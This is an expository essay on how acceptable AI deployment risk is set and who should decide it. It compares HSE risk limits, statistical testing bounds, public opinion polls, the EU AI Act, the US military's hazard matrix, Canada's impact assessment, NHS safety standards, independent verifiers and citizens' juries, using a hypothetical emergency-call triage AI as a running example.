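| Deaths (N or more) | Yearly limit, slope 1 | Yearly limit, slope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50 |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 500 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |
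| 5 million | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 50 trillion |

Whether a site passes can depend on the slope. Suppose a chemical works has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an explosion that kills 60 people, and a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a toxic leak that kills 600. Accidents that kill 50 or more then have a combined frequency of about 1 in 9,000 a year, which is within HSE's limit. Accidents that kill 500 or more have a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, which is half the limit if the slope is 1 but five times the limit if the slope is 2.

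Those who favour a steeper slope can point out that a large disaster overwhelms hospitals and can destroy a whole community. The opposing argument is that a death is no less bad for the victim or the family when nobody else dies, and that money spent on preventing rare disasters might have prevented more deaths in common accidents. The table also shows that the steeper line is more lenient about small accidents, because both lines pass through the same point. A regulator who wants to be strict about both small and large accidents therefore has to move the point as well.

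HSE says the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit even dam failures. Applying it to an AI system that could kill millions is therefore speculative, and no one could check with any confidence that a system meets the limits in the bottom row of the table.

A limit on each site also allows the total risk across a country to grow with the number of sites. If 100 sites each just met HSE's criterion, the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people somewhere would be about 1 in 50 a year. For software, someone has to decide whether the limit applies to each customer's installation or to the whole product. Applying it to the whole product is safer, since a single fault may affect every installation on the same day.

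### What testing can establish

A limit is of little use if nobody can tell whether a system meets it. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value at which so clean a run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

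*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This rule gives the self-driving car's three million failure-free miles. For aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours, it requires three billion failure-free hours, which a fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would take a century to fly. One failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

The rule also means that comparing a system with humans requires a lot of testing. If human drivers kill one person per 100 million miles, a self-driving fleet needs about 300 million miles without a death to show with the same confidence that it is no worse. Modest limits take less testing to verify, but under heavy use even a low failure rate can produce many failures. If an AI system passes 10,000 test runs without a failure, its failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300 failures a day at a million daily requests.

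These figures also assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Ten thousand rewordings of the same question provide much less evidence than 10,000 independent trials. The assumption does not hold at all for attackers, who search for inputs that make a system fail and then use them repeatedly. Risk limits far below what testing can confirm have to be supported by analysis, which has its own chance of being wrong.

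### Why people accept some risks and reject others of equal size

Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer, tried in 1969 to infer the acceptable level of risk from the risks people had already accepted. He compared the benefits of activities such as driving, skiing, hunting and electricity generation with the deaths they caused per hour of exposure. He concluded that people accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from a voluntary activity than from an involuntary one with the same benefit, and that acceptable risk rises steeply as the benefit grows. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) uses Starr's work to argue that efforts to govern AI have largely skipped the question of what trade-off between risk and benefit society accepts.

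Starr's method assumes that if people have put up with a risk, they find it acceptable. But some may not have known about the risk, and others may have had no alternative. A family that lives beside a chemical works because the rent is low has accepted the danger only in a weak sense.

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people in Oregon, members of a civic group and their spouses, to rate 30 activities and technologies for risk, benefit and acceptability. The participants thought many of the existing risks were too high, which undermines the assumption that society had settled on acceptable levels. They would tolerate more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones with equal benefits, and they were also more tolerant of risks that were familiar and under their own control. Dread and unfamiliarity accounted for much of the pattern in the ratings,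 and nuclear power rated high on both. The sample was small and unrepresentative, but it was enough to show that expected deaths alone do not determine which risks people find acceptable.

British regulation has followed public feeling of this kind. After four young people died canoeing in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for companies that run adventure activities, even though the historic death rate was low. HSE says this was because society expects a very high standard of care from organisations that take young people into such situations.

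These attitudes toward risk are at least partly rational. It matters morally whether someone chose a risk and whether the people exposed to it benefit. Even the dislike of unfamiliar technologies makes some sense, because experts' models of a new technology are more likely to be wrong.

### How much AI risk the public says it would accept

Many people see advanced AI as new, imposed on them by others and possibly catastrophic, so the Oregon study suggests they would make strict demands, and recent American surveys mostly find that they do. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's national survey *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 40.3 per cent called generative AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 23 per cent called it that risky for themselves.

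The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, commissioned a survey of 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025. Respondents first read that superhuman AI means systems that significantly exceed the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks, and that proponents expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks. According to the institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 64 per cent then said that nobody should ever develop such AI, or that developers should do so only after confirming that they can control it and make it safe.

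The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a similar answer from 1,007 likely voters recruited in June through opt-in web panels. Of these, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. When respondents had to choose between policies, their answers depended on the alternatives. They preferred mandatory safety standards to a temporary ban on more powerful systems by 66 per cent to 21, but they preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 to 17. Someone who saw only the second result could overestimate support for a ban.

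Respondents give up nothing by agreeing that AI should be safe, so questions that specify a trade-off are more informative. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86 per cent of US adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9 per cent would not. Opinion is much more divided when the trade-off involves national advantage. Public First polled Americans online for POLITICO in September 2026. According to Sputnik (2026), the Russian state news agency, 43 per cent would accept the United States falling behind other countries for the sake of safer systems, and 37 per cent would accept risk to keep the lead. The two polls used different samples and questions, but the contrast suggests that many Americans do not regard slower development as much of a sacrifice.

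In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys and found more negative views than positive ones in all of them. Wording did affect the answers, and 37 per cent of respondents took a middle answer when the polling organisation Pew offered one.

None of these questions is about a maximum tolerable probability, and a quick poll probably could not produce a useful figure for one. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 per cent thought human extinction from AI likely, yet only 6 per cent of the whole sample ranked AI among their top two issues. Some of the 27 per cent may think politicians can do nothing about it. Others may have used "likely" loosely, in which case a regulator could not treat their answer as a considered estimate.

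People may answer more thoughtfully when asked about a particular use. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) presented respondents with a scenario in which people use generative AI to resolve legal conflicts, then asked them how acceptable the risks were and had them explain the trade-off. Public deliberation goes further by giving participants evidence before they choose.

Even the cautious majorities leave the hardest part, deciding how much remaining risk is acceptable, to whoever applies a rule of "only once it is proven safe."

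### Accepted standards and the EU AI Act

Most everyday safety decisions don't involve a number. HSE expects companies to start with recognised good practice, such as a guard on a machine's moving parts, whatever the estimated risk, and says this is usually enough. Inspectors can quickly check whether a company follows good practice, and companies know in advance what they have to do. But a standard can be absurd outside the setting it was written for, as in HSE's example of a furniture workshop that would have to be as clean as a medicines factory. New hazards often have no established good practice, and when companies write the standard themselves, meeting it may show only that they agree with one another.

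Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino's criticism of the European Union's AI Act centres on the last problem. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser, 2023) summarises their paper, which they wrote while the law was still a draft. The Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI, such as a system that evaluates university applications, to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. The European Commission wanted providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", while the Parliament wanted to also consider what was reasonable.

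Fraser and Bello y Villarino favour the Parliament's approach. A provider could always take one more measure, so a requirement to reduce risk "as far as possible" doesn't specify when the provider has done enough. The Commission had already insisted on this standard for medical devices, without room for economic considerations, and the industry's responses suggested that companies kept weighing costs but concealed it.

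In practice, technical standards would determine when providers could stop reducing risk. Providers would show compliance mostly by certifying themselves against a standard, and once they had matched the state of the art, they could claim to have reduced the risk as far as possible. Standards bodies, and the large companies whose practices shape the state of the art, would then decide how much risk to people's fundamental rights is acceptable. Fraser doubts that they have the human rights expertise or the political legitimacy to do so. A test of reasonableness would at least make the trade-offs visible, so that affected groups and regulators could contest them.

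The final Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, does little to answer this. Article 9 requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible". The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article does not specify the acceptable level or who judges it. Providers run the risk management, so they make the first judgement. For most of the listed high-risk uses, they also assess their own compliance, and the law presumes that a system complies if it meets the European standards written for the purpose.

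The law leaves public authorities some control. The Commission requests the standards, can decline to give them legal effect, and can issue its own specifications where they are inadequate. In November 2025 it proposed postponing the high-risk duties, partly because the standards were not ready. But a finished standard need not set a level of acceptable risk. The international standard for risk management of medical devices requires each manufacturer to set and record its own criteria. If the AI standards follow that model, the standards bodies will leave the decision to the company that wants to sell the system.

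## Choosing who makes the decision

Lawmakers who let the company that sells a system set the acceptable level of risk are, in effect, choosing that company to make the decision. They could instead choose a regulator, the organisation that will use the system, or a committee of ministers. These candidates have different knowledge and interests, so they could reach different decisions on the same evidence.

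### Six candidates

Whoever decides on deployment should understand both the system and the place where it will run. They should not profit from approving deployment, and they should feel the consequences of a bad decision. They also need the power to refuse, and they should have to justify their decision to somebody.

| Candidate | Knowledge | Independence | Exposure to consequences | Answers to | Power to refuse |
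|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's executives | Best on the system, weak on the site | None | Sales now, perhaps lawsuits later | Shareholders, courts | Full |
| Safety officer with a veto | Good on the system | Depends on who can dismiss them | Their career | Their employer | Formal, sometimes not real |
| Operator | Best on the site | Partial, since it wants the benefits | Deals with accidents directly | Its clients, courts | Full until it is committed |
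| Public regulator | Broad, may lag behind | High | Blame for accidents, little for delay | Legislature, courts | Full, in law |
| Licensed private verifier | Good on testing, limited by access | Depends on who pays | Its licence | Licensing body | Can withhold a finding only |
| Elected body | Little on the technology | High, except from politics | Votes | Voters | Full |

The people who built a system usually know it best, but they gain if it goes on sale. Giving the decision to someone else makes it more independent but less well informed. An operator knows things that the developer does not, such as that there is a care home beside the level crossing, but often relies on the developer for everything else. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) mentions Michigan's unemployment insurance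 agency, which depended on an outside company for data about its automated system. When the state's auditor general asked for data, the agency did not supply complete data on time, which hampered later audits. An agency in that position cannot properly judge the risk it is accepting.

Feeling the consequences helps only if the decision-maker feels harms and benefits in roughly the right proportion. A company's executives feel the lost sales from a refusal immediately, but they may have left before anyone sues over an approval. A regulator has the opposite bias, because newspapers will blame it if it approves a self-driving car that kills someone, but hardly anyone will blame it for the deaths that an earlier approval would have prevented. Operators often feel the two more evenly. An ambulance service, for example, benefits from faster responses and also has to face the families when something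 goes wrong. But none of the six normally bears the physical risk.

The power to refuse matters most, because without it a decision-maker's other qualities can't stop a deployment. A safety officer's veto is weak if the chief executive can dismiss the officer for using it. A regulator may have the legal power to refuse but too few engineers to use it well, and some regulators let a manufacturer's own staff make findings for them. An elected body has the best claim to decide whose lives to protect, but ministers can't read hundreds of safety cases a year, so they are better suited to setting the rules and deciding on a few very large risks.

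Since no candidate is good at everything, governments tend to divide the decision. To compare three ways of dividing it, suppose a company sells an AI that listens to emergency calls and ranks them by urgency. Dispatchers normally send ambulances in that order but can change it. The main hazard is that the AI ranks a cardiac arrest too low and the patient dies waiting. Engineers expect this to happen once in 50 years at each control room, and the ambulance service plans to use the system in 30 control rooms for ten years.

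### The US military's risk matrix

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E, sets out how military programmes should handle hazards. It defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate official "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". It has no equivalent of HSE's fixed limits, so much depends on who the official is.

Engineers first give each hazard a severity category. A hazard is catastrophic if it could kill someone, disable someone totally and permanently, do significant irreversible damage to the environment, or cost $10 million or more. It is critical if, for example, it could put three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. The marginal and negligible categories cover smaller injuries and losses. The engineers then judge how likely an accident is over the life of the system, and the two judgements together give the level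 of risk:

| Probability over one system's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (likely to occur often) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (will occur several times) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (likely to occur sometime) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (unlikely but possible) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
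| Improbable (so unlikely that it may never occur) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A hazard drops out of the matrix only if designers eliminate it, and no amount of training or warning counts as elimination.

More senior officials decide whether to accept higher risks. Slides from the NDIA (2014), a defence industry association, quote the rules in force at the time. The program manager, who runs the project, accepted medium and low risks. Serious risks went to an official at the level of program executive officer, and high risks to the component acquisition executive, who heads procurement for a service such as the army.

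A user representative also takes part, and must formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. When a system enters service, the representative is a command or agency that represents its users. In other cases, such as tests, it is the command or agency responsible for the people, equipment and environment at risk. The representative must be at an equivalent level to the official who accepts the risk, which makes it harder for the official to use rank to pressure the representative.

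For the emergency-call AI, the chance of at least one death at a given control room over ten years is about 18 per cent, which fits the standard's description of a remote hazard as "unlikely but possible". A remote, catastrophic hazard is a serious risk, so a program executive officer would sign, with the user representative's agreement. But the standard also describes each probability level for a whole fleet. The engineers expect six deaths across all 30 control rooms, which fits the fleet description of an occasional hazard as one that will occur several times. That makes the risk high, and the component acquisition executive has to sign. The fleet reading seems right because the same model will make the same mistakes in every control room.

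The scheme is weakest when engineers call a catastrophic hazard improbable, which generally means a probability below one in a million. The risk then counts as medium, and the program manager, who is accountable for the project's cost and schedule, can accept it without the user representative's formal agreement. Yet very small estimates are the most likely to be wrong by a large factor if the underlying model is mistaken. An overoptimistic estimate therefore both understates the risk and gives the decision to the most junior of the three officials. To address this, an independent assessor could set the probability level, or the scheme could require a senior signature for every catastrophic hazard, however unlikely it seems.

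The catastrophic category also has no upper limit, so the same official can accept a hazard that could kill one person and an equally likely hazard that could kill 5,000.

If accident reports or user feedback show that an accepted risk is higher than people thought, the standard requires the appropriate official to accept the revised risk. The standard itself may change. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists an amended version from September 2023 as current, and 2024 slides in the NDIA archive describe a working group whose options included revising the standard, adopting an outside one and cancelling it.

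### Canada's impact levels

The Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that federal institutions use to make or support decisions affecting people's legal rights, privileges or interests. A local ambulance service would fall outside the directive but could follow its procedure voluntarily.

The procedure starts with a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Staff answer 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about precautions, worth up to 77. If the precautions earn at least 80 per cent of their maximum, staff deduct 15 per cent from the risk score. The result, as a percentage of 169, gives the impact level and determines who must approve the system:

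| Impact level | Score | Approver in the 2023 text | Approver proposed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or none) | 0–25% | None | Assistant deputy minister |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | None | Assistant deputy minister |
| III (high) | 51–75% | Deputy head | Deputy head |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | Treasury Board | Treasury Board |

The deputy head is a department's most senior official, and the assistant deputy minister is the one responsible for the programme. The Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers, so elected politicians approve the systems with the greatest impact.

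The right-hand column comes from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat now tells departments to approve their assessments as well as review them. This matches the proposed wording, so the government seems to have adopted at least part of the proposal.

Suppose the emergency-call AI scores 135 points for risk, or 80 per cent. The Treasury Board would have to approve it. If the ambulance service also earned 62 points for its precautions, the risk score would fall to about 115, or 68 per cent, and the deputy head could approve it. With this deduction, a system needs Treasury Board approval only if its raw score is about 89 per cent or higher. Rewarding precautions makes sense, but many of the questions are about whether processes and documents exist, which does not guarantee that they work. At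 either level, a human would have to make the final decision on each call, so dispatchers could not leave the ranking to the AI.

Adding up points can also hide a severe danger. The questions about impact are worth 52 points, fewer than the 55 for questions about data. A system with the worst possible answers on impact would score only 31 per cent from those answers alone, which is level II. Its other answers would probably raise the level. Under the American matrix, by contrast, the possibility of a death is enough to make a hazard catastrophic.

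More worryingly, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells staff who do not know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. The department that wants the system fills in the questionnaire, and if it knows little about the system's risks, it can end up with a lower impact level and a more junior approver than if it had studied them carefully.

Departments must post the results online before they start using the system, which offers some protection. From level II upwards, they must also consult outside experts, at least two at level IV, and publish the review or a summary. Under the 2024 proposal, these experts would also review the questionnaire, which would help because the answers determine who decides.

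### England's two signatures

England's health service divides the decision between the manufacturer of a health IT system and the organisation that deploys it, according to what each controls. The standard DCB0129 is usually described as applying to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the deploying organisation, and each must write and sign off its own safety case. The details may have changed, so anyone applying the standards should check the current versions.

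For the emergency-call AI, the company would sign off on the product, perhaps relying on tests with recorded calls. The ambulance service would sign off on its own use of the product. It would need to know how well the AI works with local accents, how many dispatchers work at night, and what they do when the system fails. The company cannot know all of this, but it can test the model more thoroughly than the service can.

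| Scheme | Who signs for the emergency-call AI | Who else has a say |
|---|---|---|
| US military | Component acquisition executive, or program executive officer if judged per control room | User representative, who must agree |
| Canada | Treasury Board, or deputy head if the precautions score well | Outside experts, who advise |
| England | The company for the product, the ambulance service for its use | Each can refuse its own signature |

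The English arrangement makes the best use of what people know, but both signers want the system to go ahead. Canada's ministers are more independent of the project but know less about it. The American user representative can block a decision, so the role is stronger than an adviser's. However, the representative acts for the people who use the system or for a command whose people the system exposes to risk. Emergency callers have no commander, and nobody signs on their behalf under any of the three schemes.

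### Independent verification organizations

A newer proposal is to give the technical examination to an independent verification organization (IVO), a licensed private body that checks whether an AI system meets stated requirements. Kalkar and colleagues stress that its findings are evidence, not verdicts. A regulator, court, insurer or buyer still has to decide what to do about them. For the emergency-call AI, the official would still sign, but would have test results from someone other than the seller.

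In this design, a separate oversight body grants the licences, and each licence covers a defined kind of work. An IVO licensed to evaluate AI tutors for schools would need another licence to evaluate emergency dispatch. The oversight body would inspect a random sample of evaluations, along with those that had serious consequences or led to credible complaints. It could order new tests at the IVO's expense and revoke the IVO's licence if it kept doing poor work. However, nobody has yet established how to certify AI evaluators, and many of the methods they would use still need validation. Early licences would therefore have to depend on expertise and good record-keeping, which do not show that a test measures what it is meant to measure.

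Every finding would have a limited scope, much as an approval does, and would list what the evaluators left out. If an IVO had tested the emergency-call AI only on adults speaking English, the ambulance service could not rely on the finding for calls from children. An update to the underlying model would require a new review. Since leading AI companies release a new model about every two months, an ambulance service that always took the latest one would need about six reviews a year. It would probably do better to keep one version for longer.

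The IVO could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. This is valuable because a company might otherwise pass by withholding evidence that would have made it fail.

American legislatures have moved quickly. Kalkar and colleagues list these laws and bills as of October 2026:

| Law or bill | Status | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted April 2026 | A state commission studies whether IVOs would be useful |
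| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Voluntary pilot with up to five IVOs |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Large frontier developers need yearly independent audits for catastrophic risk from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Organisations can apply for IVO status, but no company has to use one |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 |
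| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Voluntary licence for IVOs |
| Great American AI Act | Federal draft, June 2026 | Federally licensed IVOs audit frontier models twice a year |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Very large frontier developers need an assessment every six months |

Of the enacted laws, only the one in Illinois requires AI developers to undergo an audit, and that audit covers catastrophic risks from the most capable models. None of the laws would require anyone to evaluate the emergency-call AI. Kalkar and colleagues criticise the focus on catastrophic risks because it neglects more common harms and because organisations that use AI need evidence about their own circumstances. Such an audit is useful against dangers that a model poses wherever it is used, but it does little to help an ambulance service decide whether the AI ranks calls well enough.

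Liability is less settled. In Connecticut, a company whose system has passed verification can obtain "evidentiary support" for civil cases. If the family of a patient sued over a badly ranked call, the seller could point to the IVO's finding. This gives companies a reason to volunteer, but a careless evaluation could weaken the family's case. The federal draft would protect IVOs from lawsuits unless they committed wilful misconduct. If a legislature combined the two rules, the seller could rely on a careless finding and the IVO would be protected from a lawsuit over it, so the family might recover nothing from either.

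The case for immunity is that few small verifiers could insure themselves against claims from a major disaster, so without protection they might leave the market. A cap on damages for negligence would deal with this while still giving them a financial reason to be careful.

### Would verifiers paid by developers be lenient?

One objection to private verification is that verifiers have a reason to be lenient, since they want their clients to come back. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the market for credit ratings before 2008. Banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and could go to another agency if the first did not give the top rating. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed.

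Shopping around would cause trouble even if every verifier were honest. Suppose that each has a 10 per cent chance of passing an unsafe system by mistake, and that their mistakes are independent. A company that can try up to five verifiers, and show the public only the favourable result, has a probability of

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 per cent

of getting an unsafe system through. Real verifiers may share methods and therefore mistakes, which would reduce the benefit of trying again. On the other hand, a company that knows which ones are lenient needs only one attempt.

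Kalkar and colleagues' main proposed remedy is a compulsory fund that companies would pay into. An administrator would choose the IVO for each job, and a company could object only if the IVO had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the qualifications. The IVO would write down its plan before testing and be paid for completing each stage. It would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults, and it could not sell the company advice on fixing them. If the company and the IVO disagreed about a finding, a second IVO could examine it, paid from a reserve that neither side controlled.

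Some companies already have to pay for scrutiny they do not control. American drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992, and public companies fund the board that oversees their auditors. Voluntary funding is less secure. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board that reviews its decisions on users' posts, but the board still depends on Meta to replenish it.

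A compulsory fund would largely stop companies from shopping around for an evaluator, since they could no longer choose one. It would do less about the shortage of qualified evaluators. Many evaluators come from the same professional and social circles as the staff of AI companies, and some may hope to work there later. Kalkar and colleagues admit that nobody yet has a good way to manage these conflicts of interest. All four belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they too have an interest in the growth of independent evaluation. Their fund would need a law that compels companies to pay, and none of the enacted laws, as they describe them, creates such a fund.

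### How the allocation fails

A scheme can assign every decision to a suitable person and still leave nobody responsible for the whole risk. Under MIL-STD-882E, officials accept risk one hazard at a time. Suppose the emergency-call AI has 40 independent hazards, each with a 2 per cent chance of causing a death during the system's life. Each counts as a serious risk because its probability is remote, so a program executive officer could accept all 40. But the chance that at least one causes a death is about 55 per cent. A single hazard with that probability would count as a high risk and go to a more senior official.

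When two parties sign, each can also honestly assume that the other has dealt with a risk. The company might call its product safe because it assumes that a nurse rechecks every low-ranked call within five minutes, while the ambulance service might have no such nurse because it assumes that the product is safe without one. To prevent this, one named person should accept the total risk after seeing an estimate of it, and should confirm that each party has agreed to whatever the other is relying on.

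Other signers understand the whole risk but cannot refuse to sign. If the ambulance service has already dismissed half its call handlers and switched off the old software, its safety officer has no realistic alternative to signing. Canada's procedure partly guards against this. Staff complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, so the department knows early whether it will need ministers' approval. But formal approval can still come after the department has spent most of the money.

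Outsiders can't easily tell whether a signer is able to refuse approval. If a gate has never blocked a proposal, it may be a formality, or developers may be withdrawing weak proposals because they expect a refusal. Records of delayed, altered and withdrawn proposals would help distinguish the two, as would knowing what happened to the last person who refused.

Finally, the signer may never learn that someone disagreed. The presidential commission on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* found that the people who decided to launch did not know that engineers at the booster rocket manufacturer still opposed launching. Moving a decision to a more senior official can make it more likely that objections are lost, because the evidence passes through more managers, each of whom shortens it. The Department of Defense requires each programme to keep a record of its hazards, precautions and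 risk acceptances, but does not require the record to include objections.

Kalkar and colleagues would keep unresolved disputes between a company and its verifier visible in the record. Objections from inside an organisation should be kept visible too, in the objector's own words. If a dispatcher thinks the AI mishandles callers who cannot speak, the dispatcher's note should be attached to the form the chief executive signs.

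## Giving the people who bear the risk a say

A dispatcher who distrusts the emergency-call AI can at least attach a note to the form that the chief executive signs. People who phone for ambulances could die if the AI ranks their calls too low, but they have no way to add a note, and most of them will not know that the system exists.

### Reasons to ask them, and reasons not to

One argument for giving people a say is that they should consent to the risks they bear. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2020) quotes a complaint from residents of Phoenix, Arizona, about Waymo's self-driving cars: "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test." But no company can get consent from every pedestrian, and if each resident had a veto, no city would have robotaxis or even buses. A say in the collective decision is a weaker substitute for consent, because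 people who lose a vote haven't agreed to the risk.

Affected people also know things that experts don't. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium onto the hills of Cumbria in northern England. Government scientists expected the soil to bind the caesium, so at first they restricted sheep sales for three weeks. But their evidence came from clay soils, and on Cumbria's peaty hills the grass kept taking up caesium. The last restrictions ended in 2012. The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and found that they had noticed mistakes the scientists missed. In one trial, the scientists penned sheep in small plots, and the farmers warned that hill sheep would not thrive there. The scientists later abandoned the trial.

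Legitimacy is a third reason to give these people a say. A limit on risk depends on values, and people have more reason to accept a limit they dislike if they had a fair chance to influence it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes a rule for allocating donor organs based on time on the waiting list and the years of life a recipient would gain. After several rounds of public consultation, officials replaced it with one based on ten variables, and doctors and patient groups widely praised the change.

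Consultation takes time, however, and delay can kill people too if the new system would be safer than what it replaces. Organised groups can also dominate. Katherine Levine Einstein, David Glick and Maxwell Palmer studied the minutes of planning meetings in Massachusetts and found that only about 15 per cent of those who commented on new housing supported it. Many of the people who would have moved into the homes did not yet live in the town. The same difficulty arises with the emergency-call AI, because the patients it would save by moving their calls up the list don't know in advance that it will save them.

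The objection that ordinary people lack expertise is weaker. People who can't check a proof can still judge a trade-off once someone explains it. In 2019, two juries in Manchester and Coventry considered whether AI should explain its decisions even if that made it less accurate. *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* (Carter, Aquino and colleagues, 2024) reports that the jurors preferred accuracy only in the health scenarios.

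*Understanding Risk*, a 1996 report by a committee of the US National Research Council, proposed a way to combine the two kinds of knowledge. Officials had tended to involve the public only after experts had finished their analysis, if at all. The committee wanted analysis and deliberation to alternate from the start. Affected people would help decide which harms to study, analysts would study them, and the group would discuss the results and perhaps ask for more work.

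For the emergency-call AI, deaf people who phone through a text relay might ask in the first round how the system handles their calls. Suppose the analysts, who had not thought to test relay calls, then find that the system underrates cardiac arrests four times as often on them. The callers could not have measured this difference themselves. The group can now discuss specific options, such as delaying the launch or having a nurse check every relay call. The committee accepted that routine decisions don't justify this much effort, which fits the idea of deliberating once about a whole class of systems.

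### The forms available

| Form | What it decides | How it can become a formality |
|---|---|---|
| Public hearing | Nothing directly, but officials must listen | Staff have drafted the decision before anyone speaks |
| Citizens' jury | Recommendations from a small group that has studied the evidence | The organiser narrows the question, or no official has to reply |
| Seat on an advisory committee | A share in the committee's advice, sometimes with a vote | One lay member faces a dozen specialists and gets the papers the night before |
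| Survey | Nothing, though it shows how opinion divides | The sponsor chooses wording that produces the answer it wants |
| Formal method for combining preferences | A limit, or a list of acceptable options | Whoever runs it chooses the options and how much each group counts |

An official can prevent much of this by promising beforehand to follow the result or publish reasons for not doing so. South Korea's government made such a promise in 2017, when it paused construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, and asked a panel of citizens whether to resume. After a three-day session, 59.5 per cent of the 471 participants favoured resuming. The government restarted the work, although the president had campaigned against nuclear power.

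Panels are expensive, so organisers may want to simulate them with AI. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested this on the Shin-Kori panel by building AI agents from the records of real survey respondents. The agents reproduced neither the panel's starting opinions nor how those opinions changed. Agents that debated each other did not consistently come closer to the real panel than agents that reasoned alone. More capable models may do better, but they still couldn't consent on residents' behalf.

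Many AI developers don't consult the public about risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored one company 10 per cent on consulting the public or regulators about its risk tolerance, because it found no evidence that the company had asked the public what level of risk was acceptable.

### A jury on diagnostic AI

In March and April 2023, Carter and colleagues asked a citizens' jury in what circumstances, "if any", Australian health services should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. A recruitment agency wrote to 6,000 randomly chosen households, received 109 eligible replies, and selected 30 people to match the population by gender, age, ancestry, education and place of residence. Each juror received A$1,015.

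The jurors spent 15 days online, watching videos from four experts and sending in questions, then met for three days in Sydney. They wrote the recommendations in their own words and kept only those that at least 24 of them supported. Two fell ill before the Sydney meeting, so 28 took part in the final deliberation.

The jurors made 15 recommendations, 13 of them unanimously. They wanted a national charter for AI in health care and an independent body to manage it, chaired by someone from outside both the health system and its investors. Under Recommendation 10, the closest to a deployment rule, regulators should approve an AI system only if it performs at least as well as current standard practice, and should recheck it regularly. One juror objected to making diverse training data compulsory, because a specialised dataset might serve a minority group better.

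This is good evidence that lay people can agree on conditions for deployment after a few weeks' work, but weaker evidence of what Australians in general would accept. Only 1.8 per cent of households produced an eligible volunteer, and 37 per cent of the jurors had degrees, compared with 26 per cent of the population. The organisers excluded anyone who could not speak English in a group, though these people may be among the patients a diagnostic AI serves worst. All four expert speakers were also authors of the study, so the jurors heard from no experts outside the study team. Recommendation 10 leaves open whether an AI that finds more cancers but causes more false alarms performs "better".

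No official had to act on the recommendations. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, an editorial in the same journal, said that their real value would come only from putting them into practice. An Irish jury had a similar problem. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports that 24 people met from September to December 2024 and called for strong regulation. Participedia, an online collection of public participation cases, says the jurors passed 25 recommendations, each with at least 80 per cent support. In February 2025 they were still waiting for the government's response and wrote an open letter to two ministers asking for one.

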